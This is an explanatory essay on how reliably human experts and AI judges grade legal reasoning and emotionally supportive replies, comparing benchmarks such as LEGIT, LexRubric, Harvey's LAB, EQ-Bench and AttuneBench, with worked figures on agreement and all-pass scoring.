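Expert rubrics are expensive. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexRubric*, spent about $154,000 on reference answers and rubrics for 872 Chinese legal questions. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, found a cheaper source of expert opinion in court judgments, where a judge has already listed the issues and decided them. Their dataset, LEGIT, contains 24,406 Korean civil and administrative cases. They built and used it in five steps:

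1. They removed cases in which the judge has discretion over the result, such as claims for damages, using keywords that a lawyer had chosen.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, listed the facts in each judgment and turned them into a description of the case.
3. The same model arranged the dispute as a tree. At the top is the claimant's demand, with the court's final order. Under each issue are the smaller issues on which it depends, each with a party's argument and the court's conclusion. The model then made a second pass to correct errors, and the researchers corrected the 300 test cases by hand.
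4. The model under test received the facts and the demand. It wrote out its reasoning, which researchers call a *reasoning trace*, and predicted the final order.
5. An AI judge went through the issues one at a time. It decided whether the trace covered each issue and, if so, whether it reached the court's conclusion.

In one case, the beneficiaries of an insurance policy sued the insurer for payment after a death. The policy covered the death only if it resulted from an accident that was sudden, fortuitous (due to chance) and external. The court dismissed the claim. The model o3 wrongly concluded from a paramedic's report that the person had choked, which would count as an external cause. A smaller model, EXAONE 3.5, never listed the three conditions and analysed the wrong questions.

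A correct final order earns 5 points. The issues below the top of the tree share 2 points for coverage and 3 for correct conclusions. Suppose the insurance tree has four such issues: whether the policy covers the death, and the three conditions. A trace that correctly predicts dismissal, covers two issues and gets one right scores 5 + 1 + 0.75, or 6.75. A trace that covers all four issues and gets three right, but orders the insurer to pay, scores 0 + 2 + 2.25, or 4.25. A bare guess of "dismissed" would score 5. Half of the score can therefore be earned by guessing, as with any grader that checks only conclusions, although the other half can help distinguish a reasoned answer from a guess.

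Seven Korean lawyers, in two groups that worked separately, graded traces for 44 cases containing 300 issues in total. Their alpha was 0.87, far above the agreement between PRBench's experts. Part of the difference arises because Lee and colleagues calculated alpha on the score for the whole case. Small disagreements can cancel out in that score, and half of its points depend on an order that is easy to compare. The lawyers also had an easier job, because the court had already decided every issue and they only had to compare the trace with the court's conclusions.

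This makes the grades more reliable but somewhat less valid. A tree contains only the arguments that the parties raised and the court addressed, so a good argument that neither side thought of earns nothing, and a defensible conclusion that the court rejected counts as wrong. Lee and colleagues also excluded discretionary cases, which make up much of the law that lawyers would be most likely to disagree about.

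Lee and colleagues then compared ten AI judges with the lawyers. GPT and Gemini models reached an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74. Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, the version with 12 billion parameters reached 0.53 and the version with 4 billion only 0.20. On this evidence, the smallest judges barely agree with lawyers, even when given the court's conclusions. This matters because a developer who needs millions of verdicts will be tempted to use a small judge.

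But larger judges do not always grade better. When Gemini 2.0 Flash disagreed with the lawyers, it was nearly always too generous, crediting traces with issues they had not covered and conclusions they had not reached. Lee and colleagues explain that such judges accept legal concepts that are similar but not the same. Smaller versions of a model, such as GPT-4.1 mini, were stricter than the full version and agreed more with lawyers. The researchers attribute the better agreement to this strictness. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma probably cannot follow the material, a problem that more capability would solve, but more capability does not by itself make a judge strict.

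Under their instructions, the lawyers had to treat the dismissal of a suit and the rejection of a claim, for example, as different outcomes. A Korean court dismisses a suit that has a procedural defect, without deciding who is right, and rejects a claim that fails on its merits. The claimant gets nothing either way, so an AI judge that reads for the general meaning may treat the two as the same. But the difference matters to the client, who can often fix a procedural defect and sue again. If the judge gives full credit to plausible errors like this, a policy in training could learn to write them.

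The trees made the judges more consistent. Lee and colleagues also had the judges give each trace a single mark from 0 to 10, after providing them with the full judgment and a description of what several of the marks meant. The judges agreed with each other much less on these overall marks than on the scores they built up issue by issue.

### Exam grades in Germany

German law schools grade legal reasoning on a scale from 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams. The highest and lowest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average, more than the gap between zero and a pass. Only 42% of the marks fell within one point of the answer's average.

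German law students learn to name the rule, define its elements, match the facts to each element and state the result. Nagl and colleagues wrote a 100-point rubric around these steps and tested it on 15 cases, each with one solution by a person, one by a person with AI help and one by an AI system. Three reviewers graded all 45 solutions without knowing where they came from. Even with the shared rubric, their highest and lowest marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average. The average of the three marks was much more reliable than a single mark, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84.

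An AI judge, GPT-5.4 mini, tracked that average fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76 (1 would be a perfect match) and a kappa of 0.60 for pass/fail decisions. The judge was off by 10.8 points on a typical solution, but it was too high about as much as it was too low. A randomly chosen reviewer would often have been further from the average.

All six AI judges in the study by Nagl and colleagues did worse on solutions written by AI than on those written by people. The study used a statistical test of whether a judge could stand in for a human reviewer. GPT-5.4 mini matched or beat three of the five reviewers on human-written solutions, but none on AI-written ones. These figures are very uncertain because there were so few solutions and reviewers, and the 95% confidence interval for "three of five" runs from 15% to 95%. Still, an AI writes every attempt in RL, so a developer who validates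 a judge on student essays may overestimate its reliability.

The judge also tended to disagree with the reviewers when a solution reached its result by a different route from the reference solution. German examination law protects such answers when they are defensible, but a policy trained with this judge could learn to avoid them.

Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GradeLegal*, looked at how much a judge needs to know about the task. They had 27 models grade 16 answers to a timed public-law exam, about a city's ban on feeding pigeons, and 71 take-home papers on a criminal case. They measured agreement with the human grade by quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for grades on a scale. It counts each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of four points weighs sixteen times as much as a gap of one. GPT-5 did best:

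| What GPT-5 received | Public law | Criminal law |
|---|---|---|
| A general instruction to grade | 0.576 | 0.309 |
| Specific instructions and a sample solution | 0.793 | 0.392 |
| Specific instructions and a rubric | 0.846 | 0.557 |
| Specific instructions, a sample solution and a rubric | 0.911 | 0.599 |

Many of the other models were close to chance when given only the general instruction. The rubric helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution did, although the sample solution contained more detail. A sample solution shows what a perfect answer looks like, but not how many points an incomplete one deserves.

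GPT-5's weighted kappa of 0.911 with the instructor in public law equals the agreement between the instructor and human assistants who used the same rubric. But GPT-5 gave exactly the same grade as the instructor on only 29% of the public-law exams, and it was off by at least two points on a third of them. In criminal law, it matched the instructor on 12% and was off by at least two points on 58%. Weighted kappa can still be high because small misses lower it only slightly when the grades are widely spread, and the instructor's grades ranged from 1 to 15.

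The gap between the two subjects may have little to do with the law. The criminal-law papers were more than four times as long as the public-law exam answers, and students had months to write them instead of five hours. The public-law instructor wrote the rubric for that exam, while an outside expert wrote the criminal-law rubric afterwards. Each set also covers only one case, so these results don't show whether criminal law is harder to grade in general.

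### Agreement on a criterion and agreement on a ranking

A judge can be unreliable on single criteria and still rank models well. The final version of LexRubric has 649 questions and 12,337 yes-or-no criteria, about 19 per question. Three legal experts graded six models' answers to 50 of the questions. The benchmark's AI judge, Qwen3.6-27B, gave the same verdict as an expert on 79.36% of the criteria, for a kappa of 0.589. But when Chen and colleagues ranked the models by score, the judge and the experts put 90% of the pairs of models in the same order. Over hundreds of criteria, a model's wrong passes and wrong fails tend to cancel out.

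The way Chen and colleagues built the benchmark may also have helped keep the ranking stable. They tested the rubrics on three models of different sizes from the same family and flagged questions on which a smaller model clearly beat a larger one or the scores barely differed. Experts approved repairs to these rubrics, and the researchers dropped questions that still failed to separate the models. This probably removed many bad criteria, but it also favoured rubrics that confirm the expected order, which makes a stable ranking less surprising.

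GRPO ranks several attempts by one model at the same question, so grading errors have much less chance to average out than in a benchmark that ranks models over many questions. If two attempts differ on a single criterion, the judge's verdict on it decides which one training will favour. Agreement on rankings is good evidence that a leaderboard is sound, but the 79% figure matters more when choosing a grader for training.

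An AI judge's reliability also depends on the kind of legal work. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI judges with human experts on case analysis, document drafting and consultation. In the consultation tasks, each criterion is a decisive fact that the client left out and the model has to ask about.

| AI judge | Case analysis | Drafting | Consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
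| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

These are correlations with the experts' scores. Testing GPT-5.1 only on case analysis would not have revealed its poor performance on consultation.

PLawBench and LexRubric also differ on how much a criterion should cover. PLawBench gives credit for reasoning only if the steps follow in the correct logical order. Chen and colleagues object that criteria like these make the judge weigh several requirements at once, and they prefer to test one point at a time. Single-point criteria are easier to grade, but a response could meet them all by stating the rule in one place and the key fact in another, without connecting them. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal software and promotes its own benchmark, similarly complains that an answer can name the right doctrine but apply it incorrectly,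 and that a score made up only of yes-or-no criteria may not reveal this. A rubric can include criteria for these connections, as PRBench's category for applying the law does, but the experts then have to foresee each connection that matters.

### When every criterion has to pass

Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, chose a harsher standard for its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) than PRBench and LexRubric, which give partial credit. It announced LAB on 6 May 2026 (LawNext, *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB*, 2026). Harvey describes each task as an instruction, a file of client materials and a piece of work that the AI agent must produce for review, much as a junior lawyer would. The tasks listed in *harveyai/lab* (Marten, 2026) include drafting a management services agreement, marking up an engagement letter and finding weaknesses in an opponent's summary-judgment papers. *CS224R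 Final Writeup*, a Stanford student project that used LAB for training, reports 1,251 tasks in 24 practice areas and 74,990 expert-written criteria, or about 60 per task.

An agent completes a task only if its work meets every criterion, and its *all-pass rate* is the share of tasks it completes. *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reports that the leading models completed less than 10% of the tasks. The standard is strict for a practical reason: if a contract is right on 59 points out of 60, a supervising lawyer still has to check all 60 to find the error.

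A low all-pass rate does not mean that most of the work is bad. If a model meets each of 60 criteria with the same probability, and the criteria are independent, its all-pass rate is that probability multiplied by itself 60 times:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | All-pass rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% |
| 94% | 2.4% |
| 96% | 8.6% |
| 99% | 54.7% |

Going from 94% to 99% would look like modest progress under partial credit, but it multiplies the all-pass rate by more than 20.

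Real failures are unlikely to be independent, partly because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose a model meets 99% of the criteria on one task in six and 93% on the rest. It still averages 94%, but its all-pass rate is about 10% instead of 2.4%, and nearly all of its complete passes come from the easy tasks. A single mistake can also cause several failures, as when a response to the New Hampshire question misses the privacy argument and fails three criteria. If LAB's criteria were always met or failed in groups of three, a task would have only 20 separate chances to fail, and a model that met 94% of the criteria would have an all-pass rate of 29%.

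An all-pass rate just under 10% could therefore come from a model that makes a few mistakes on almost every task, or from one that does flawless work on a tenth of the tasks and poor work on the rest. A law firm could make good use of the second model if it knew which tasks were safe, but it would have to check everything the first one produced. A reader needs the average share of criteria met and how much it varies across tasks, as well as the all-pass rate, to tell the two apart.

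All-pass scoring also magnifies small differences between judges. Take a model that really meets 94% of the criteria, independently, and have three judges grade it:

| Judge | Criteria passed | All-pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 94.0% | 2.4% |
| Lenient: passes one in five of the criteria the model missed | 95.2% | 5.2% |
| Strict: fails one in a hundred of the criteria the model met | 93.1% | 1.3% |

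The lenient judge and the strict judge disagree on about 2% of the criteria, yet the lenient judge's all-pass rate is four times as high. The strict judge would reject a flawless piece of work 45% of the time, because it could wrongly fail any of the 60 criteria. In LexRubric, the AI judge and the experts disagreed on about 21% of the criteria. LAB's criteria may be easier to apply, but its all-pass rates are comparable only if the same judge graded the same tasks. The default judge in the Stanford project is a Claude model. According to LawNext, Harvey has put only part of the dataset on GitHub, so a score on the public tasks may differ from a score on the full set.

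The criteria can also be wrong. If outside lawyers rejected LAB's criteria as often as they rejected PRBench's, a typical task would contain three or four that another expert would not accept. An answer that ignored those criteria would lose a few points under partial credit, but under all-pass scoring it would get zero, the same score as a memo that applied the wrong statute.

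## What counts as emotional intelligence in a conversation?

Psychologists have spent about 35 years defining the skill behind a good emotionally supportive reply and writing tests for it, but they still disagree about how to score the tests. A developer who wants a grader for emotional support has to resolve the same question, without any equivalent of the statutes and court judgments behind a legal rubric.

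### The four-branch model

*Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) defines emotional intelligence as how well people reason about emotions and emotional information. It treats emotions as signals that some people read and use better than others. Fear, for example, signals a threat. Other psychologists use the term for a collection of traits such as optimism and motivation. Defining emotional intelligence as an ability suits grading better because an ability, unlike a trait, can produce right and wrong answers.

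The model divides emotional intelligence into four branches. For example, a friend might write, "Mum died three weeks ago, and everyone keeps telling me she had a good long life."

| Branch | What it covers | With the grieving friend |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Recognising and expressing emotions accurately | Noticing the irritation in "everyone keeps telling me" |
| Using | Drawing on feelings to help with thinking | Knowing that someone in fresh grief may not be ready to plan or decide anything |
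| Understanding | Knowing what causes emotions and how they combine and change | Seeing how a kind remark can feel like a dismissal |
| Managing | Regulating one's own and other people's emotions for their wellbeing | Writing a reply that leaves room for the grief |

The model's creators used it to design the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), and published a revised version in 2025. Some questions show a face and ask which emotion it expresses. Others describe people interacting and ask which response would bring about a particular feeling. People who are good at one of the four abilities tend to be good at the others, and the results of the 3,000 people who took the revised test fit that view. A psychologist can therefore learn something about how well people manage emotions by testing how well they recognise them.

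### Four ways to mark one question

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, reproduce a question from the Geneva Emotional Competence Test, which deals with feelings at work. A colleague you get along with tells you, in tears, that he is losing his job and that you will take over his projects. You have a meeting in ten minutes. You can:

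- (a) listen until he seems calmer, and perhaps arrive late;
- (b) cancel the meeting, take him for coffee, tell him he has every right to be sad and ask how you can help;
- (c) say you are sorry, but that the meeting is very important and you may find time to talk later in the week;
- (d) bring him to the meeting with your supervisor, so that you can plan the handover together;
- (e) cancel the meeting and offer to start on the handover at once.

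One way to set the answer key is by majority vote. Mayer and colleagues first recommended this, reasoning that people share emotional expression because it evolved. An answer that 75% of people choose earns 0.75 points. If most people pick the coffee in (b), someone who rejects it because of a problem the others missed will lose points. A vote also gives everyone equal weight, and *Inferential Emotion Tracking reveals impaired context-based emotion processing* warns that people may not be equally knowledgeable about emotions.

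A panel of psychologists might instead prefer (a), which comforts the colleague without giving up the meeting. *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* (Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues, 2014) compared expert and majority scoring keys for the original MSCEIT, using answers from 729 people in French-speaking Belgium. Scores from the two keys had correlations above 0.90 on 97 of the 141 questions, but on 12 questions the correlation was close to zero or negative. The general agreement does not prove the experts right, since they may share the public's assumptions. On several questions, the answer experts considered best was not the one associated with the highest ability.

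Fiori and colleagues also found that most of the questions were too easy to distinguish good test-takers from excellent ones. A grader with this weakness would stop being useful for training once the policy became decent.

The Geneva test bases its answer key on conflict-management theory. The five options represent five ways of handling a conflict: accommodating, collaborating, compromising, competing and avoiding. The theory specifies when each is appropriate, and each is the right answer to 4 of the 20 questions, so someone who always accommodates other people would score 20%. *Measuring Teachers' Social-Emotional Competence*, which describes a similar test for teachers, favours keys based on theory because they make clear why a response counts as effective. Mayer and colleagues object that psychologists may not all accept the theory, and that even a good theory fits the evidence imperfectly.

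The remaining option is to ask the colleague, which psychologists call *target scoring*. He might want (e), because an orderly handover would let him leave with some dignity, or (c), because he hates crying in front of people. Mayer and colleagues discarded target scoring because it works only for some questions and because the person may react in an unusual way. That objection is sensible for a test that thousands of people will take, but someone talking to this colleague has to deal with his reaction, however unusual it is.

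For the revised MSCEIT, eight psychologists used manuals summarising the research to mark the answers, discussed their disagreements, and threw out questions without a clear answer. LegalBench similarly leaves out questions on which reasonable people may differ. Excluding such questions makes a test more reliable, but most moments in a conversation about losing a job have no clear answer.

### Models beat people on the tests

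Schlegel and colleagues gave five standard tests to six models: two versions of ChatGPT (4 and o1), Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot 365. Two of the tests require identifying what a person in a story is feeling, and three require choosing the best way to handle the person's emotions or one's own. Each model took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people, mostly students, who took the tests when psychologists validated them.

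The researchers then had ChatGPT-4 write new questions for each test, and 467 people answered both sets. The new versions were about as difficult as the originals, and people's scores on the two correlated at 0.46. The model could therefore write workable questions as well as answer existing ones, which suggests that it had done more than memorise the answers.

The researchers describe this kind of knowledge as a prerequisite for being a good emotional companion, but it may not be sufficient. In the question about the colleague, the test-maker states that he is "very sad and desperate". A real colleague might say, "It's fine, honestly," and leave the listener to work out that it isn't. The test-maker also supplies five possible responses and considers one of them correct. In a conversation the model has to think of the response itself, and telling someone that he has every right to be sad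 can sound warm or hollow depending on the words around it.

Tests also measure what people can do when they try their hardest, not what they usually do, as Fiori and colleagues point out. A model that picks the best option when asked to may still answer a sad message with a list of tips, because nothing in the message indicates that tact is being tested.

The correct answers on one of the five tests come from appraisal theory, which explains emotions by how people interpret events. The human average on that test comes from Australian undergraduates, who have probably read less about the theory than is in the models' training data. Part of the models' lead could therefore come from exposure to the theory.

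### From choosing a reply to writing one

EQ-Bench, a public benchmark of emotional intelligence in language models, has changed in response to such problems. In the first version, from 2023, models predicted how strongly the characters in a dialogue would feel various emotions. Scores correlated at 0.97 with those on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) argue in *AttuneBench* that such a strong correlation makes it unclear whether the benchmark isolates emotional intelligence.

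In the third version, EQ-Bench 3, the model has to write. LLM Stats' *EQ-Bench* describes 45 role-play scenarios, in most of which the model replies to three messages in turn. In one scenario from EQ-Bench's *EQBench3 Report*, the model plays an employee who suspects that a co-worker has blamed them for lunchroom thefts. The boss seems to believe the accusation and might look down on anyone who reopens the matter.

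An AI judge scores each scenario against a rubric and also compares transcripts from two models that faced the same scenario. The EQ-Bench site named Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge in May 2025. The comparisons produce an Elo score, a relative rating best known from chess. According to EQ-Bench, they cover eight qualities, including demonstrated empathy, depth of insight and "appropriate validation and/or challenge for the scene". The site also rates models on traits such as warmth and compliance, but these do not affect the Elo score.

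Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, earned 30.8 for the lunchroom scenario, 45.9 out of 100 on the rubric overall and an Elo score of 391. LLM Stats lists scores for only two models, 1586 for xAI's Grok 4.1 Thinking and 1585 for Grok 4.1. xAI has since released newer models, so these figures don't show which model is best now.

EQ-Bench 3 comes closer to real support than a multiple-choice test does, but most of its user messages are written before the test begins, so the next message is usually the same whether the model's reply was wonderful or insulting. (A simulated user can react, but that brings other problems.) The scenarios also have no real person who could report whether a reply helped. The AI judge decides whether someone needs comfort or a challenge, so its verdict is a form of expert key with a language model as the expert.

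### Asking the person who had the conversation

AttuneBench, which appeared in May 2026, returns to target scoring. Pareto, which sells data for training AI, made it with Thoughtful Labs. Pareto's *Introducing AttuneBench* argues that only the participant can say how a conversation felt or which reply would have been welcome.

Eleven American adults, five of whom reported a mental health diagnosis, had 200 conversations with language models. For each conversation, the software assigned one of 50 topics, such as money, politics, friends or hobbies, and one of eight models, whose name the participant did not know. Participants rated their mood before and after on a standard list of 20 feelings, and they could mark any point where their mood changed.

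The participant then went back through the conversation and answered at least ten yes-or-no questions about the model's behaviour at each turn. They answered each question twice, once for what the model had done and once for what they would have preferred. The model used these preferences to write a second reply. The participant wrote a third, which could borrow from the other two, and compared all three in pairs.

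This gave Lubrano and colleagues a record of what each participant felt and wanted, which they used to test eleven models. Each model read the conversations one turn at a time, without seeing the participant's notes. It wrote its own reply and predicted the participant's feelings, yes-or-no answers, and ranking of the three existing replies. A composite score from 0 to 100 combined most of these results.

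The composite scores ranged only from 50.1, for Grok 4, to 54.3, for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much more in how well they predicted which replies people preferred. Lubrano and colleagues measured this partly with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Three replies form three pairs, and ordering two of those pairs correctly gives a tau of 0.33. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average tau, 0.34, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.30.

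Five of the eleven models had a negative average, which means that their rankings ran against those of the participants:

| Model | Average Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.015 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.030 |
| Grok 4 | −0.125 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | −0.127 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.135 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored so close to zero that guessing would have done about as well. The other three scores are more worrying for anyone who wants to use a model as a judge. If GPT-5.4 ranked a policy's attempts as it ranked these replies, training would push the policy slightly away from what the participants wanted.

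The negative scores may arise because participants prefer replies they wrote themselves, since one of the three replies was the participant's own. A model that preferred polished AI prose would then get the ranking wrong even if it had read the participant's emotional needs correctly. Researchers could test this by comparing only the two replies that a model wrote.

### Reading a feeling and choosing a reply

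The four branches are correlated in people, but Lubrano and colleagues found little sign that the language models best at recognising feelings were also the best at choosing replies. All eleven models were poor at naming the participants' feelings, scoring between 0.23 and 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gave partial credit for similar emotions. Because these scores hardly differed while the preference rankings varied widely, skill at naming feelings cannot explain much of the variation in the rankings.

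The same thing happened when the researchers compared conversations instead of models. In the 40 conversations after which participants felt worse, the models scored lowest at naming feelings, averaging 0.20 compared with 0.29 when moods improved. But the models were also most accurate in these conversations at predicting which of two replies the participant preferred, at 56%. Perhaps it is easier to guess what an upset person wants to hear than to identify the exact mixture of feelings they have.

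Even two measures of what participants wanted ranked the models differently. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at ranking replies but worst at predicting participants' yes-or-no answers about the behaviour they preferred, with 76.7% correct. Mistral Large led on those questions with 82.7%. Across all conversations, the correlation between the two skills was slightly negative, at −0.10. A person can say they want fewer questions and more advice, and then choose the reply that asks a good question.

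In one version of the test, the models also received the participant's mood before the conversation and the results of several psychological questionnaires, but most models' composite scores did not improve. The models also scored lower at naming the feelings of participants with a mental health diagnosis (0.20) than of those without one (0.31). A developer who trained a model only on people without a diagnosis could produce one that misreads many of the people who seek support.

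Eleven participants are too few to support general claims about what people want. Some contributed many more conversations than others, and all were native English speakers living in the United States. The two Opus models together led the preference test for seven of the eleven, so even within this group the ranking depended on the person. The researchers also assigned the topics, so the participants had not necessarily come for help. Three outsiders who tried to predict the participants' preferences in seven conversations chose the preferred reply between 50% and 72% of the time, which suggests that the task is hard for people too. (How far people agree when they grade empathy is a separate question.)

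Pareto also has a commercial interest in the result. If synthetic conversations and AI judges cannot replace the people concerned, developers will need to buy more data from companies like Pareto. Members of its own annotation team took part in the study. But the conversations and code are public, so other researchers can check the scores and repeat the study with a larger group.

A study by researchers without that interest reached a similar conclusion by another method. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models in Chinese and English on 480 items written by experts. Some have a correct answer, such as which emotion a character feels or how serious a psychological crisis is. Others require a conversation, and for these Lv and colleagues compared the models in pairs and calculated Elo scores. GPT-5 and the Chinese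 model Kimi K2 had almost opposite strengths:

| | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a correct answer, Chinese | 63.0% | 51.8% |
| Questions with a correct answer, English | 53.8% | 46.9% |
| Recognising a crisis, English | 64.4% | 51.7% |
| Rank in conversation, Chinese | 9th of 9 | 2nd of 9 |
| Rank in conversation, English | 8th of 9 | 1st of 9 |

GPT-5 won only 1.4% of the English comparisons between the two that did not end in a draw. Lv and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to give a brief acknowledgement and then a structured list of solutions. But a single score for "good conversation" would have hidden that GPT-5 came second in English on helping people regulate their emotions, while coming last on sounding natural.

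The row on crises matters most for training. If a developer rewarded only the more appealing conversation, the policy would move toward Kimi K2's strengths, and the developer could not tell from the reward that the policy was worse at recognising someone in danger.

The skills are better described as separate than opposed, since some models did well or badly at both. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average in both languages on the questions with correct answers and came third in Chinese conversation, although it was only seventh in English. Qwen3-235B did badly on both kinds of task in English. Lv and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences teaches models to imitate the language of empathy without the reasoning behind it, but they compared finished models and would have to vary the training to test this.

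Some of their answer keys are also open to dispute. In one question, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal "immature" without saying how to improve it, and the junior replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The answer marked correct is aversion or dissatisfaction, but most models chose grievance. The experts may well have the more natural reading. But the junior colleague is fictional, so nobody can check, and plenty of people in that position would feel both.

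### What the reply is supposed to achieve

AttuneBench uses answers from real people instead of invented ones, but they answer immediately after the conversation. Its answer key therefore records what they wanted at that moment, which may not be what helped them. Fiori and colleagues give the example of an employee who suppresses anger after criticism from a supervisor. This is a good way to stay on good terms with the boss but a poor way to protect self-esteem and relieve frustration. Skill at reading the employee's anger can't settle which aim matters more.

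In one of Lv and colleagues' scenarios, four possible aims conflict. A woman prepares a candlelit dinner for her wedding anniversary. Her husband comes home late and without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, replied that her husband had remembered a colleague's occasion but somehow forgotten her most important day. Lv and colleagues praise the reply for putting her unspoken hurt into words. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings and moved on to ways of communicating with her husband.

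If the aim is to comfort her now, Doubao's reply is better. She hears that someone understands why the evening hurt, while a list of communication techniques may feel like homework at that moment.

A different reply could be better for her later wellbeing. If Doubao's sentence sends her into a midnight argument that she regrets for weeks, a cooler reply would have been kinder, but she may be better off for having heard it if her husband has neglected her for years. A grader would have to know what happened next. Surge AI, which sells training data, advertises a leaderboard called Antidote on its *DAYJOB* page that rewards the answer "that leaves you better off a month later". Professionals such as doctors and lawyers grade it by reading the answers, so they have to judge what is likely to help without observing whether it did.

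Accuracy is a third aim. She has said that her husband was late and brought no gift, but not that he forgot the date, and he may have an explanation she hasn't heard. A strictly accurate reply would separate what he did from why he did it. She might feel that the reply takes his side and give it a low rating for making that distinction.

The fourth aim is to respect what she wants for herself. She may want to complain for ten minutes and go to bed, to repair the evening, or to think about whether to stay in the marriage. Each would call for a different reply, and the model may have to ask which she wants. Respecting her answer could also mean helping with a choice that the developer, or a panel of psychologists, thinks is bad for her. Most people would accept limits to this when someone's life is in danger, but a disappointing anniversary is far less serious.

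These aims also differ in how easily a grader can measure them. The woman could rate her comfort within seconds. Grading accuracy requires comparing the reply with what she wrote, and grading respect for her aims requires finding out what they are. Measuring her wellbeing takes weeks, and the result still depends on what her husband does. A developer under pressure to produce millions of rewards will find immediate comfort by far the easiest to grade. The developer could combine all four in a weighted score, but the weights would then determine whether the policy learns to tell her that her husband forgot or to ask what he said when he came in.

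## How reliably can people and AI judges grade empathy?

A developer who wants to reward comforting replies still needs graders who can recognise them. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) compared how communication experts, crowdworkers (paid members of the public) and language models graded the same conversations. They define empathic communication as acknowledging and responding sensitively to someone's emotions and experiences to make the person feel understood. This definition concerns what a reply expresses, so graders can apply it to a chatbot without deciding whether the chatbot feels anything.

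### Three experts, a crowd and a model

The researchers sampled 50 conversations from each of four collections, each with its own grading scheme. In every conversation, a person tries to support someone with a problem.

| Scheme | Conversations | Questions | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | Short chats about an emotional situation | 3 | 1–5 |
| EPITOME | Posts and replies from mental health forums on Reddit | 3 | 0–2 |
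| Perceived Empathy | A personal story and one written reply | 9 | 1–7 |
| Lend an Ear | Live chats with a simulated person about a problem at work | 6 | 1–5 |

Two communications professors and a junior scholar, who all co-wrote the paper, each answered all 21 questions. Crowdworkers gave 2,844 answers, which the researchers averaged when a conversation had several. Three models also graded everything, and the main results use Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper measures agreement with weighted kappa, as does the study of GPT-5's grades for German law exams.

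Across all questions and all pairs of experts, the median was 0.58, with a range from 0.11 to 0.84. Gemini's agreement with the middle of the three expert grades had a median of 0.60, and the crowd's had a median of 0.33. (The paper's discussion puts the crowd at 0.20, but the values in its table give 0.33.)

Crowdworkers gave higher average grades than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions, and some interpreted replies in the opposite way. In one chat, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different..." The experts called this dismissive because it treats one person's trouble as something everybody has. One of four crowdworkers agreed, and the others thought the reply validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more, or demonstrated understanding. A reward model trained on such grades could learn to reward dismissive replies.

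Gemini's 0.60 does not show that it grades better than an expert. The experts' 0.58 compares one person with one other person, while Gemini's score compares it with the middle of three opinions, which partly cancels out individual quirks. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in software engineering. When it also compared each human rater with the pooled ratings of the others, the best AI judges from three earlier studies scored below the humans overall.

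A rough calculation suggests the same here. If weighted kappa behaves like a correlation and the experts' errors are independent, a fourth expert of the same quality would agree with the average of the first three at about 0.68 (0.58 ÷ √((1 + 2 × 0.58) ÷ 3)). Gemini would then be a somewhat worse grader than another expert but still a much better one than the crowd.

Unlike the experts, Gemini was also given the researchers' guide to empathic communication, which recommends validating feelings before solving problems, and three examples with expert grades in its prompt. Gemini scored highest in a supplementary comparison, with a median across the questions of 0.53, compared with 0.52 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.40 for GPT-4o. All three models are now old, but He and colleagues found that the newer Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not grade consistently better than the original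 judges, one of which was GPT-4.

People wrote every reply in the study. Nagl and colleagues found that AI judges were less reliable at grading AI-written legal solutions, so a developer would have to check whether they are also less reliable at grading AI-written condolences.

### Visible acts and inferred ones

Agreement depended heavily on the question:

| What the graders assessed | Expert with expert (median) | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
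|---|---|---|---|
| Offers practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Tries to explore the person's experiences and feelings | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Shifts the focus to the supporter | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Paraphrases to demonstrate understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validates the person's emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
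| Communicates an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

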